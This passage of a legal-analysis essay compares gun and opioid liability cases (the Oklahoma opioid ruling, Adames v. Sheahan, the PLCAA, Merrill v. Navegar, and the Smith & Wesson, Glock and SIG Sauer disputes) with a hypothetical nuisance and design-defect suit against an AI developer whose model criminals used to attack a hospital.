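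The first was that the state had not shown a violation of a public right. The majority defined such a right as one to something people share and cannot divide, like air, water or a public road. Patients take opioids and suffer harm individually, and their injuries remain private however many patients are injured. The majority added that polluted water has no beneficial use, whereas opioids relieve pain.

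The second was control. Johnson & Johnson sold its drugs to wholesalers, who sold them to pharmacies and hospitals, and doctors decided which patients got them. The company could not control any of these people, and it had still less control over the other 97% of the opioids. The majority said that a manufacturer has no common-law duty to monitor how consumers use or misuse a product after the sale. It also said that the company could not abate the nuisance, since it had already stopped promoting opioids and addiction would continue even if it paid for the entire plan. In the majority's view, Balkman had funded public services, which was the legislature's job, rather than ordering anyone to stop doing something.

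The third was that liability might never end. An ordinary negligence suit in Oklahoma has a two-year time limit, but nuisance claims against manufacturers avoid such limits because the plaintiff can say the nuisance is still going on. Balkman had held the company responsible for drugs it sold more than 20 years earlier. The majority asked whether sugar companies would next have to pay for obesity, or car makers for lung disease.

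The Oklahoma majority relied heavily on the Chicago decision but went further on two points. It found no public right, where the Illinois court had doubted there was one but left the question open, and it made control a requirement, which the Illinois court had expressly refused to do. Oklahoma's ruling is therefore harder for a future plaintiff to overcome, at least in a state that follows it.

Justice Edmondson, the dissenter, also thought the $465 million judgment should be reversed, but he would have let the state's claim continue. He argued that the majority had overlooked the limit in the statute, which requires an unlawful act or a breach of duty. In his view, Johnson & Johnson was liable because it had deceived doctors, and a company that sold sugar honestly would not be liable. He also denied that a nuisance must involve land. A wagon left across a public street was a nuisance at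 common law, although it is movable property and may be nowhere near its owner's land.

Edmondson also rejected the requirement that the harm still be stoppable. In a 1908 New York case, the court let a jury decide whether a fireworks display that injured a bystander was a public nuisance, although the display was already over. Oklahoma's statute allows damages for the harm a nuisance did before it ended. Edmondson would have sent the case back to recalculate what the company owed, based on its share of the market in the years when it marketed opioids deceptively. This would have removed much of the unfairness that troubled the majority, because the company would no longer have paid for its competitors' pills. It would not have answered the majority's point about public rights, although he argued that epidemics had always been a subject of nuisance law and that addiction was a disease.

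### Control, remedy and public right in the hospital example

After these cases, a government that sues over any product, including California in its nuisance suit against OpenAI, faces three questions: whether the public holds the right at stake in common, whether the defendant controls the thing that does the harm, and whether a court order could end that harm. In the hospital example, a state attorney general would be a more likely plaintiff than the hospital.

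The attorney general would have a stronger argument on control than Chicago or Oklahoma had, because a developer that hosts its model never hands it over and can refuse any request. The Oklahoma majority said that manufacturers need not monitor a product after selling it, but that reasoning fits a hosted model poorly, because the developer is still supplying the product and was already monitoring its use.

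But the developer controls the model, not everything it produces. Once the group has copied the malicious code to its own machines, the developer cannot recall it, just as a dealer cannot recall a gun it has sold. Timing would therefore matter. If the group wrote its code and emails after the developer's monitoring flagged the accounts, the developer could have prevented that work, or at least made the group do it elsewhere. If the group already had what it needed, closing the accounts would have come too late. The developer also has no control over the criminals, and the same lack of control was part of the Illinois judges' reasoning about the gun dealers.

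The attorney general can make none of these arguments about a downloadable model. Publishing the weights is like selling a gun or a pill, except that a pill is gone once somebody takes it and a gun cannot be copied. The Oklahoma majority's worry about endless liability is also strongest here, because a copy downloaded in 2026 may still be running in 2040, whereas a developer can end new misuse of a hosted model by retiring it.

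Control also affects what a court could order. A judge could require the developer of a hosted model to review flagged accounts within two days and close those that belong to criminals, and could check compliance from the developer's records. This resembles the limit on repeat gun sales that Chicago wanted, which the Illinois judges thought a dealer could obey without controlling guns already sold. The order would not end attacks on hospitals, because the group could move to another company's model or download one, and the developer would cite the Illinois opinion on this point. The strength of that argument may depend on whether the attorney general describes the nuisance as AI-assisted hacking in general, which no order against one developer can end, or as this developer's practice of ignoring its own warnings, which the order would end.

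Money would be harder to get, because the hospital's $40 million is compensation for a past loss and an abatement award is supposed to pay for ending the nuisance. A judge who followed Balkman might list the programs that would protect the state's hospitals, such as backup systems and security staff, estimate their cost for a year, and order the developer to pay it. The developer would object, as Johnson & Johnson did, that it was paying for attacks that didn't involve its model. Its logs might at least allow a fairer division of the cost than market share, since they could be used to identify the attacks that did.

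A city or county that owned the hospital might have a better claim as the owner of damaged property. Illinois allowed school boards to sue asbestos companies for the cost of removing asbestos from their buildings because it counted contamination as property damage. A public hospital could similarly argue that malicious code contaminates its network. But that would be an ordinary tort claim, and the hospital would have to establish a duty.

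The public-right objection remains however much control the developer has, because it concerns the kind of harm, not the defendant's conduct. One hospital lost $40 million and its patients lost care. On the Illinois and Oklahoma courts' reasoning, those are private injuries, even if there are many patients. An AI model also has many lawful uses, like the phones and cars that worried the Illinois judges. The attorney general's best reply would be that an emergency department is closer to a public road than to a pill. Everyone in the area depends on it, whether or not they are ill, and when it closes, ambulances must take patients elsewhere. The argument would be easier to make if the group had shut down a city's water supply or emergency phone line.

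The hospital's strongest evidence, the unanswered flag, also concerns only one criminal group. Public nuisance concerns harm to the public at large, so the attorney general would want to show that the developer had ignored hundreds of flags and that many attacks had followed. Even then, Chicago's case suggests that a court may see the attacks as many separate crimes rather than a single public nuisance. The flag is more useful in a claim for negligence or negligent entrustment. Chicago also pleaded negligent entrustment but did not appeal the trial judge's dismissal of that claim, and the Illinois Supreme Court expressly left open whether a dealer could be liable for selling to a particular buyer who would foreseeably let someone else use the gun illegally.

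Both courts also deferred to lawmakers partly because the government already regulated guns and opioids in detail. AI developers face no regulation as comprehensive, so that argument is weaker for them. A cautious judge might still leave it to legislators to declare AI misuse a public nuisance. The Illinois judges pointed out that their legislature had declared dozens of activities public nuisances, including fishing with illegal equipment and planting willow trees beside a highway.

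## Adames v. Sheahan: gun design-defect claims and the 2005 immunity law

Josh Adames's parents sued Beretta over the design of its gun, whereas the Brooklyn and Chicago suits concerned how gun makers sold their products. The parents said a safety device costing about $10 could have prevented their 13-year-old son's death, and Beretta's witnesses agreed that it would have. The parents still lost, and no jury heard the case. Congress had passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in 2005, two months after a trial judge ruled against them, and the Act applied to pending suits.

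### The shooting and the safer designs

On May 5, 2001, Billy Swan, who was also 13, was home alone and found three guns in a box in his parents' closet. One was a Beretta 92FS, a semiautomatic pistol that his father, a jail officer, had bought for work. According to the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), Billy discovered that a button released the magazine, the removable case that holds the bullets, and thought taking it out unloaded the gun. But a bullet can remain in the chamber, ready to fire. When Josh came over, Billy put the magazine in his pocket, pretended to shoot, and pulled the trigger. A juvenile court found that he had committed involuntary manslaughter and reckless discharge of a firearm, and put him on probation.

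Josh's parents sued Beretta and the sheriff who employed Billy's father. The claim against the sheriff failed because storing that pistol at home was not part of the father's job. In the claim against Beretta, the main design change they proposed was a magazine disconnect, which stops a pistol from firing when the magazine is out. Their firearms expert, Stanton Berg, testified that the device dated from 1910 and that more than 300 other handgun models had one. Beretta had built pistols of the same series with it for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The device added at most $10 to a $500 gun.

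The parents also proposed a clearer sign that the chamber was loaded, a warning on the gun, a built-in lock, and technology that would let only authorized people fire it. Billy's mistake was common. In a Johns Hopkins survey of 1,200 people, about 35% thought a pistol could not fire with its magazine out or didn't know. Billy's father, who had to pass a firearms course every year, didn't know that his own pistol could fire without its magazine.

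Beretta replied that there was no market demand for the disconnect. For 20 years most police agencies had preferred pistols without one, because an officer who released the magazine by accident would be holding a gun that could not fire.

An intermediate appeals court accepted this answer. It held that the design was not defective, largely because Beretta had made the pistol for police and soldiers. But it would have let a jury decide whether Beretta should have warned people that the gun could fire with the magazine out, since the manual never said so. Both sides then appealed to the state's highest court, where Beretta relied on the new Act.

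### What the 2005 Act bars and what it allows

The Act, which the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2010) sets out in full, begins with eight findings. The first two concern the right to bear arms. In the others, Congress said that people were suing gun companies over crimes committed with guns that worked as designed, that the government already regulated guns heavily, and that the companies should not be liable for such crimes. It called liability for harm "solely caused by others" an abuse of the legal system that threatened other industries. It also said the suits had no basis in the common law, feared that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might uphold one anyway, and accused plaintiffs of using the courts to get around legislatures.

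The Act tells every federal and state court to dismiss what it calls a "qualified civil liability action." This is any civil or administrative proceeding against a maker or seller of guns or ammunition, or against a trade association, over harm resulting from someone's "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. It covers claims for damages, court orders and abatement. It applies whether the plaintiff is a victim or a government, so it reaches city nuisance suits like Chicago's. The Act then lists six exceptions, which remain in the current U.S. Code:

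| Exception | What a plaintiff may still bring |
|---|---|
| Convicted supplier | A victim's suit against someone with a conviction for supplying a gun for use in a crime |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se | A suit against a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it, or whose violation of a safety law counts as negligence |
| Predicate exception | A suit against a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm |
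| Contract or warranty | A suit over a broken promise connected with the purchase |
| Product defect | A suit over death, injury or property damage from a defect in design or manufacture, unless a deliberate criminal act caused the shot |
| Government enforcement | A proceeding by the U.S. Attorney General under federal gun laws |

These exceptions don't create a right to sue, so a plaintiff still needs a claim that state law recognizes. The second exception covers only a "seller," which the Act defines as a licensed importer or dealer or an ammunition business, so it doesn't apply to a company that only makes guns. A separate clause preserves the rights of people under 17, but it adds little because it covers only suits that already fit one of the first five exceptions.

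Plaintiffs have fought hardest over the predicate exception, including in *Soto v. Bushmaster* and Mexico's suit against American gun makers. In Mexico's suit, the U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to improve a gun's design did not amount to aiding illegal sales, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*.

### How the design exception closed

Josh's parents argued first that the Act didn't apply, because the shooting was an accident and juvenile courts don't convict people. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the definition of a barred suit requires criminal or unlawful misuse, but not intent to harm or a conviction. The court inferred that Congress had left a conviction requirement out of the definition on purpose, because it included one in the first exception.

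The parents then turned to the defect exception. It does not apply when "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the shot, and the court must then treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the harm. The appeals court had thought a jury should decide whether Billy's act qualified. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a volitional act is one that a person chooses to do. Billy had not chosen to shoot Josh, but he had chosen to point the pistol and pull the trigger, which was a crime.

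The parents also pointed out that Billy's crime was not the only cause, since someone had left the guns where he could reach them. The judges answered that the Act requires courts to treat the crime as the only cause even if it was not. They also rejected an argument that the Act invades the states' powers, because Congress may displace state tort law to regulate interstate commerce.

All six justices who took part agreed, and in December 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal, as Insurance Journal (2009) reported. The parents may have lost only their claim about warnings because of the Act, since the appeals court had already rejected the design claim on its merits. But the Act also kept the state's highest court from deciding whether a pistol without the $10 part was defective.

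Without the Act, a jury could have decided whether Billy's crime was foreseeable enough to leave Beretta liable, and the appeals court had thought it was. The Act takes that question away from the jury whenever a criminal deliberately fires a gun, no matter how foreseeable the crime was or how cheap the missing safety device would have been. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue gun companies, concedes that the Act almost certainly bars design claims over intentional shootings. For example, a federal judge dismissed a claim over a drive-by shooting because a criminal had fired the rifle.

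The disputed cases are accidents, and plaintiffs have lost many of those too. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2025) ruled against the parents of J.R. Gustafson, a 13-year-old killed by a friend in circumstances almost identical to Josh's. A lower appeals court had revived that suit by declaring the whole Act unconstitutional, according to Product Law Perspective (2025). In Kansas, a man pulled the trigger while taking a gun apart in a car and wounded another passenger. The state's highest court held that the Act barred the suit because firing a gun on a public road is a crime regardless of intent, although nobody charged him.

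In California, a police officer's three-year-old son shot him in his car with the officer's own Glock pistol, and an appeals court let the officer's defect claim continue. The boy was too young to commit a crime. Glock argued that the father had broken the law by leaving the gun within reach, but the court held that the crime must cause the shot itself. A Massachusetts court had taken a broader view that year, treating a felon's illegal possession of a stolen pistol as the cause of the shot when he accidentally killed himself with it. Everytown Law argues convincingly that this misreads the Act, whose lead sponsor told the Senate that a possession offense alone would not bar a suit.

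The exception therefore mainly helps people whose guns malfunction or go off without a crime, such as an owner whose pistol fires when he drops it, and does almost nothing for victims of armed robbery.

### Merrill v. Navegar and the law before the Act

Some states had limited design suits much earlier. In 1983 California's legislature barred plaintiffs from winning a products liability suit by arguing that a gun's power to injure outweighed its benefits. Under the statute, section 1714.4 of the Civil Code, a plaintiff could still argue that the maker had chosen the wrong design when a better one was available.

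The California Supreme Court's decision in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001) shows how much depended on that distinction. On July 1, 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building, then killed himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 pistols, which took large magazines and were banned in California. He had bought them in Nevada. Navegar, the maker, had advertised a finish with "excellent resistance to finger prints" in one brochure, and its marketing director had told the *New York Times* that police criticism was flattering and increased sales.

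The plaintiffs argued that Navegar was careless to sell the pistol to the public at all, because it suited mass killing and had no legitimate civilian use. They called this negligence, hoping to avoid the statute. Five of the six justices held that it was in substance a design-defect claim, since a jury would still have to weigh the gun's risks against its benefits. The plaintiffs had expressly given up the claim the statute allowed, that Navegar should have designed the pistol better.

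Justice Kathryn Werdegar dissented. She read the plaintiffs' claim as an objection to Navegar's choice of customers, and thought a careful company would have sold the pistol only to buyers such as police and military units. Her argument has some force, because a product can be reasonable to sell to some buyers and not to others. But almost anyone shot with a handgun could make the same argument, and the majority thought that allowing it would leave the statute with no effect.

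California repealed section 1714.4 in September 2002 in response to the ruling. Baker (2003), in *A Farewell to Arms*, predicted a flood of suits and thought they would probably succeed. He also warned that a bill then before Congress might restore the immunity. The PLCAA did so for most misuse cases in 2005.

### Does a gun that works have a defect?

Even in states with no immunity statute, most courts had rejected design claims against gun makers. They usually reasoned that a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger has worked as designed, and so can't have a design defect. In 1997 the Second Circuit applied this reasoning to hollow-point bullets, whose primary function, it said, was to kill or cause serious injury. Some courts added that legislatures should decide whether guns do more harm than good.

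Baker found only one state high court that had ruled the other way. In 1985 Maryland's highest court held makers of "Saturday Night Specials," cheap and easily hidden handguns, liable for criminals' use of them. It reasoned that the guns were inaccurate and unreliable, and so nearly useless for lawful purposes. The legislature overturned the decision three years later.

The no-defect argument works well against the claim in *Merrill*, because any gun that can stop an attacker can also kill an innocent person, and a gun redesigned to kill nobody would be of little use as a gun. The argument is weaker against the claim in *Adames*. Josh's parents objected to the pistol's ability to fire in a condition in which many people would think it could not, rather than to its ability to kill. Beretta had already built a version that would not fire in that condition. A product that does its job well may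 still have a defective design if it lacks an inexpensive safety feature, such as a guard over a lawnmower's blade.

Beretta's best argument concerned the drawbacks of a safer design, which the risk-benefit test already takes into account. Under the version of the test that *Merrill* describes, a jury may consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it costs, and how it would affect the product and its users. The $10 expense was a smaller drawback than the risk to an officer whose pistol would not fire, and the Illinois appeals court was entitled to take that risk seriously. It's harder to see why the same argument should cover a pistol sold to a homeowner.

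### A safer design for a general-purpose model

AI developers have no equivalent of the PLCAA, so a court would judge the hospital's design claim under the ordinary tests if it treated the model as a product. The hospital was not a consumer of the model, so it would probably rely on the risk-benefit test, which can count a bystander's losses.

The developer would no doubt argue that the model had no defect, since the criminal group asked for working code and got it. That argument is weaker than it was for guns, because a pistol has to be able to kill to work, while a model can serve nearly all its customers without helping anyone lock a hospital out of its files. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, a model that complied did not work as intended. The refusals the developer built in would also help to prove that a safer design was feasible, as Beretta's pistols for the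 Mounties did.

However, a magazine disconnect protects people who don't realize a gun is loaded, and it would not have slowed Ferri down. To stop a deliberate criminal, a design has to distinguish him from a lawful user, as a gun that recognizes its owner would. The hospital could propose at least three ways of doing this:

1. The model could refuse when a request names a victim or makes a criminal purpose plain. This would cost lawful users little, but the group could simply leave the hospital's name out.
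2. The developer could require proof of identity before the model did advanced security work. This is close to Werdegar's idea of selling only to suitable buyers. Lawful users would lose time and privacy, and some students and small firms would fail the check or give up.
3. The model could refuse to write any code that might be used in an attack. Security engineers write such code to test their own systems, so they would lose one of the model's main uses.

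The hospital might also call automatic suspension of flagged accounts a design feature. At the false-alarm rate assumed in the *Hamilton* comparison, that would lock out 49 innocent customers for every criminal. Otherwise, the unanswered flag would matter less here than in a negligence claim, because a design claim concerns how the developer built the model, not what its staff did afterwards.

### A worked risk-benefit calculation

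Every number in this calculation is invented. Suppose criminals use the existing model in 60 successful attacks a year, each causing $10 million in losses, for a total of $600 million. Suppose 500,000 customers also use it for lawful security work.

Refusing requests with an obvious criminal purpose prevents 4% of the losses and costs $5 million in engineering and mistaken refusals. The identity check prevents 25% of the losses. It doesn't stop the other criminals because they use somebody else's account or another company's model. The check costs each lawful customer $40 in time, or $20 million in total. One in ten of these customers, 50,000 people, cannot pass or will not try, and each loses $1,000 worth of work, for another $50 million. Running the checks costs the developer $15 million, bringing the total to $85 million. Refusing all such code prevents 30% of the losses but costs each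 of the 500,000 customers $1,000.

| Design | Losses prevented | Cost to lawful users and developer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse obvious criminal requests | $24 million | $5 million | $19 million |
| Check identity for advanced security work | $150 million | $85 million | $65 million |
| Refuse all code usable in an attack | $180 million | $500 million | –$320 million |

On these figures a jury could find the existing model defective, because the identity check would save more than it costs. The jury could not base that finding on the third design, even though that design prevents the most harm.

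The result depends heavily on how many criminals would find another way. The identity check breaks even if it prevents about 14% of the losses. If it prevents only 10%, it saves $60 million at a cost of $85 million, and the existing design passes the test. The developer would therefore argue that the group could easily have gone to a competitor, much as the Illinois judges said of Chicago's gun buyers. If every developer can make that argument about the others, all may escape liability even where a check they all adopted would prevent most of the harm. A jury might reasonably discount the argument for that reason.

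The hospital would also have to prove that the safer design would probably have prevented the attack on it. Beretta's witnesses conceded this point in *Adames*, but the developer would not. If the identity check stops only a quarter of the losses, it probably would not have prevented a given victim's loss. The hospital could prove that the design was defective and still lose, unless it had evidence about the group that attacked it. Records showing that the group had opened its accounts with stolen payment cards might be enough, if they suggested that the group would have failed the check.

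For a downloadable model, the first two designs would mostly not work, because the group could strip out the refusals and no one would check its identity before each use. The remaining option is closer to the third design, a model that never learned to write such code, but that would make the model less useful to every lawful user. The hospital could instead argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own computers. That is an objection to making the product publicly available, and the developer would cite *Merrill* to argue that the hospital had not proposed a safer design.

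## Gun safety design under legal immunity: Smith and Wesson, Glock and SIG Sauer

A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to adopt a safer design, and immunity ought to weaken that reason. Gun makers are the obvious test case, because the PLCAA has shielded them from most misuse suits since 2005. The best-documented retreat from safer guns happened before Congress passed the Act, though campaigners against it may be right that it has made guns more dangerous.

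### The agreement of March 2000

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest handgun maker, faced more than 30 lawsuits. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history critical of the gun industry, says Andrew Cuomo, the federal housing secretary, threatened to add a class action on behalf of 3,191 public housing authorities. His staff approached five gun makers, and at first only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, would talk. Glock's general counsel joined the talks in February and left in early March. He and Shultz disagreed about whether anyone could build a "smart gun," one that only an authorized user can fire. Shultz thought it was possible, and on March 17 his company made a deal alone.

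In return for reforms, cities would drop Smith & Wesson from their suits. By June Philadelphia had joined 17 other local governments in doing so, according to HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000). The housing department's summary of the terms, HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, lists an external lock with every gun within 60 days, a built-in lock within 24 months, and handguns that a child under six could not readily operate. Courts and legislatures have argued over several of the other features ever since:

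| What Smith & Wesson promised | Where the same feature came up later |
|---|---|
| A magazine disconnect on any pistol, for customers who want one | *Adames v. Sheahan* |
| A manually operated safety on every pistol | The suits over SIG Sauer's P320 |
| No sales of guns that people can readily convert to automatic fire | The suits against Glock |
| Smart-gun technology in all new models within 36 months | New Jersey's smart-gun mandate |

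Beretta did not sign, and Josh Adames died less than 14 months later.

Smith & Wesson also promised to spend 2% of its annual firearms revenue on smart-gun technology. The contract, reproduced by Law Insider (2000), exempted existing designs, so the company could have kept selling its old models. It would have put the technology in all its new guns only if the eight largest makers agreed to do the same. The negotiators evidently understood that a company acting alone might lose customers.

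The rules for dealers covered much of what the plaintiffs in *Hamilton* and the Chicago suit wanted. Smith & Wesson would supply only dealers who accepted a code of conduct. These dealers could not sell at a gun show unless every sale there involved a background check. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home and collect the others after 14 days. If police traced a disproportionate number of crime guns to a dealer within three years of sale, the company had to act, and a five-member commission could require it to stop supplying the dealer. A year later New York's highest court declined to impose similar rules on gun makers.

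Some of these promises required little change from the company. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* called the settlement a sham because the company already supplied trigger locks with its handguns and was working on a smart gun. The center favors gun control, so it had no reason to play down a real victory. The city suits therefore deserve more credit for the dealer rules and deadlines than for the locks.

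### Boycott, sale and collapse

The National Rifle Association condemned the deal three days later as "a futile act of craven self-interest," in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Glock considered signing a similar agreement but refused. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and a company spokesman put the loss at about half of its sales, as the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001) reported, though other accounts put it nearer 40%. The company made an operating profit of $13 million in the year to April 2000 and lost $4 million in the next six months, according to figures from its British owner, Tomkins, in The Auto Channel (2001). It laid off about 125 workers in October 2000.

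Tomkins sold the company in May 2001 to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona firm that made gun locks. Most accounts give the price as $15 million, and Tomkins had paid more than $100 million in 1987. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report to investors, reports that the buyer also guaranteed a $30 million debt to Tomkins. The sale was still a heavy loss, though a smaller one than the $15 million price suggests.

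The new owners dropped the agreement, and the Bush administration did not enforce it. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* attributes the company's recovery partly to new high-capacity pistols and its first assault-style rifle. Smith & Wesson kept working on the smart gun, mostly with public money. In the year to April 2001, the first full year after the deal, it spent $850,000 on research into all its new products, and the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, reimbursed $820,000 of that. The next year, when the gun was still a prototype, the company spent $1.9 million and was reimbursed $1.3 million. It therefore spent about $600,000 of its own money, while the promised 2% of handgun sales would have been nearly $1.2 million.

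The PLCAA cannot have caused any of this, because Congress passed it four years after the sale, but the prospect of immunity may have contributed. By 2000 the industry had persuaded 13 states to bar suits by their cities. Cuomo later wrote that the other gun makers stopped negotiating because they expected George W. Bush to give them immunity if he won the presidency. Cuomo had a motive to blame something other than his own terms, but the reasoning he attributes to them is plausible, since few companies would risk a boycott to settle suits that a new government might soon end.

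### Smart guns and the New Jersey mandate

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law meant to guarantee a market for smart guns. It required dealers there to stop selling ordinary handguns about three years after the state found that a smart handgun was on sale anywhere in the country. The law gave gun owners everywhere a reason to keep the first smart gun out of the shops.

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell a smart gun in the United States, a .22 caliber pistol that fired only near a matching wristwatch. A shop in California and another in Maryland backed away from selling it after a furious reaction from gun owners. That year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the pistol did not meet the state law's definition of a smart gun, because anyone holding it close enough to the watch could fire it. In 2019 the state replaced the mandate with a milder rule requiring dealers to stock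 at least one approved smart gun once such guns are available. Biofire, a Colorado company, began taking orders in 2023 for a 9 millimeter pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face.

The mandate probably delayed the product it was supposed to promote, but price and doubts about reliability were also obstacles. The Armatix pistol cost about $1,800 with its watch, several times the price of an ordinary .22. Buyers who want a gun for self-defense also worry that the electronics will fail, much as Beretta's police customers worried about the magazine disconnect.

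Immunity also removes a financial incentive to make smart guns. A smart gun mainly prevents shootings by people other than the owner, such as a thief or a curious child, and the PLCAA usually protects the maker from liability for those shootings. Adding the technology therefore saves a company little in damages. If makers had to pay for some shootings with stolen guns, they could weigh the damages they would avoid against the price of the electronics. No one has estimated how much they would save.

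The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall of a dangerous crib or toaster but not a gun, because Congress excluded guns from its authority in the 1970s. The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, says that only lawsuits protect people from defective guns and that nobody knows how many people such guns injure each year. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, wants Congress to give the commission authority over guns. Until Congress does, the lack of an inexpensive safety feature on a gun that works will often lead to neither a recall nor a trial.

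### Glock's change of models

Glock, which refused to follow Smith & Wesson into its 2000 agreement, now faces suits over a design choice that the agreement would have ruled out. Criminals fit its pistols with illegal devices, known as Glock switches, that make them fire automatically. According to a report cited in a Maryland Attorney General release, 20 cities recovered more than 560 conversion devices in 2023, and at least two-thirds were Glock switches. In November 2026 the sheriff of Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000, as O'Neal (2026) reported in *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*.

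Chicago sued Glock in 2024, and Minnesota and New Jersey followed on the same day that December. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison sues Glock for making and selling handguns* (2024) alleges that the company knew how easily people could convert its pistols to fire automatically, declined to change them and promoted the "fun" of automatic fire. The state wants a court to order a new design and make Glock give up its profits. In 2025, courts refused to dismiss either state's suit. *Glock Loses Bid To Toss New Jersey AG's Gun Violence Suit* (Field, 2025) reports that the New Jersey judge ruled that the Supreme Court's decision for the gun makers in Mexico's case did not bar the state's claims. Minnesota's suit was still pending in November 2026, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

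In October 2025 Glock announced that it would drop more than 30 models, saying it wanted to concentrate on products that would drive innovation and growth. But The Shooting Wire's *GLOCK Discontinues Dozens of Popular Handgun Models* (2025) attributed the decision to litigation as well as "right-sizing," and Bearing Arms' *Gun World Buzzing Over Glock's Decision to Discontinue Dozens of Models* (2025) interpreted it as a response to the suits and to legislation. Both are gun-industry or pro-gun outlets, so they had little reason to credit the plaintiffs with influencing Glock.

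The timing does not show whether the suits or legislation led Glock to change its models. Earlier that month California's governor had signed a law that would ban sales of Glock's pistols in the state from 2026 unless the company redesigned them. That law gave Glock good reason to make the change even if nobody had sued. It is also unclear how much safer the new models are. Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* traces the claim that they resist conversion to a large Glock retailer, who was speculating in a video. Delaware still sued a year later (Delaware News, 2026), though its suit may partly concern guns Glock sold before the change.

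Court rulings may yet separate the effects of the bans from those of the lawsuits. In July 2026 a federal judge refused to halt California's ban, which the Justice Department had challenged under the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms. In September a judge in Connecticut blocked a similar ban the day before it was due to take effect, finding that the challengers would probably win. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes her objection that the state could not explain why a pistol made one day needed no regulation and an identical one made 24 hours later did. Glock sued Maryland over its ban in November. If the bans are struck down and the lawsuits survive, Glock's later designs will be much better evidence of what liability alone can do.

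### SIG Sauer's P320 and the New Hampshire law

Plaintiffs suing SIG Sauer say that its P320 pistol can fire without a trigger pull. Many are police officers whose holstered pistols went off. The company denies the claim and blames poor training and objects that catch on the trigger. These suits usually involve no crime, so the PLCAA's defect exception allows them. The P320 is therefore a rare recent example of a popular American handgun subject to ordinary product liability suits.

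Lawsuits against SIG Sauer have had mixed results. By May 2025 two juries had awarded injured men millions of dollars within a year, and at least 80 cases were pending in New Hampshire, where the company is based, according to WBUR (2025). In July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of a class action. In August a federal jury in Maine rejected the claims of David Cole, a sheriff's deputy whose holstered pistol had shot him in the leg. In November a federal jury in New York found for Michael Colwell, a Troy police officer, and SIG Sauer said it would appeal, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026).

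*After Investigation, Pentagon Unworried About M18 Pistol* (Knighton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon found the M18, a military version of the P320, safe and reliable. That finding helps SIG Sauer against the claim that the firing mechanism is itself dangerous, but helps less against the claim that the P320 should have an external safety as standard, because the M18 has one.

SIG Sauer has made some changes under this pressure. It accepts that the pistol has occasionally fired when dropped, and it offers owners a free upgrade, according to NH Business Review. In May 2025, at the company's request, New Hampshire passed a law that limits product liability claims over the "absence or presence" of four safety features, including an external safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Gunmaker Sig Sauer Asks For and Gets Liability Protection in New Hampshire* (2025). The House approved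 the final text by 200 votes to 161, and the governor signed it the next day. Supporters said the state had to help a major employer.

In practice the law mostly protects makers that leave out a safety, because the plaintiffs are suing over a missing one. As written, it also protects a maker that adds a safety and is then sued by an officer who could not fire in time, the danger Beretta cited in *Adames*. The law does not affect the 80 pending cases. One witness told the New Hampshire legislature that a 2004 law had already shielded gun makers in the state's own courts and that plaintiffs had been suing elsewhere. If he is right, the new law may change little.

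Nobody can yet measure the law's effect on safety, because SIG Sauer designed the P320 long before the law passed. The company's lobbying suggests that it expected the suits to be expensive. That is indirect evidence that liability was putting pressure on the company to change the design, although losing police customers would have done the same.

### What a credible test looks like

No published study seems to have isolated the PLCAA's effect on gun design, recalls or deaths. Campaigners often compare the years before and after the Act. Giffords' *How 20 Years of Gun Industry Immunity Has Made Gun Crime Worse* (2025), from a group that wants Congress to repeal the Act, calculates that Americans are 35% more likely to die in a gun homicide than before it. But the gun homicide rate was lower in 2014 than in 2005, when the Act passed, so the same comparison made in 2014 could have suggested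 that the Act saved lives.

The Act took effect nationwide on one day, so there is no unprotected group of American gun makers to compare with the protected ones. A researcher could instead use the state immunity laws, which took effect at different times. They might help in studying dealers, who work in one place, but a manufacturer usually sells the same pistol in every state.

Small aircraft offer a better test. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product liability suits against the maker of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. Planes on either side of the cutoff flew in the same skies and under the same rules, and each year more of them crossed it. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the cutoff to estimate what happened when the makers' liability ended. The basic logic works like this, with invented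 accident rates per 1,000 planes:

| | Planes under 18 years | Planes 18 years or older |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1994 law | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| After the 1994 law | 7.6 | 8.2 |

Accidents among the younger planes fell by 5%, perhaps because of better weather forecasts or training. If the older planes had followed that trend, their rate would have dropped to 9.5. It dropped to 8.2, about 14% below that, and the researcher attributes the extra fall to the end of liability.

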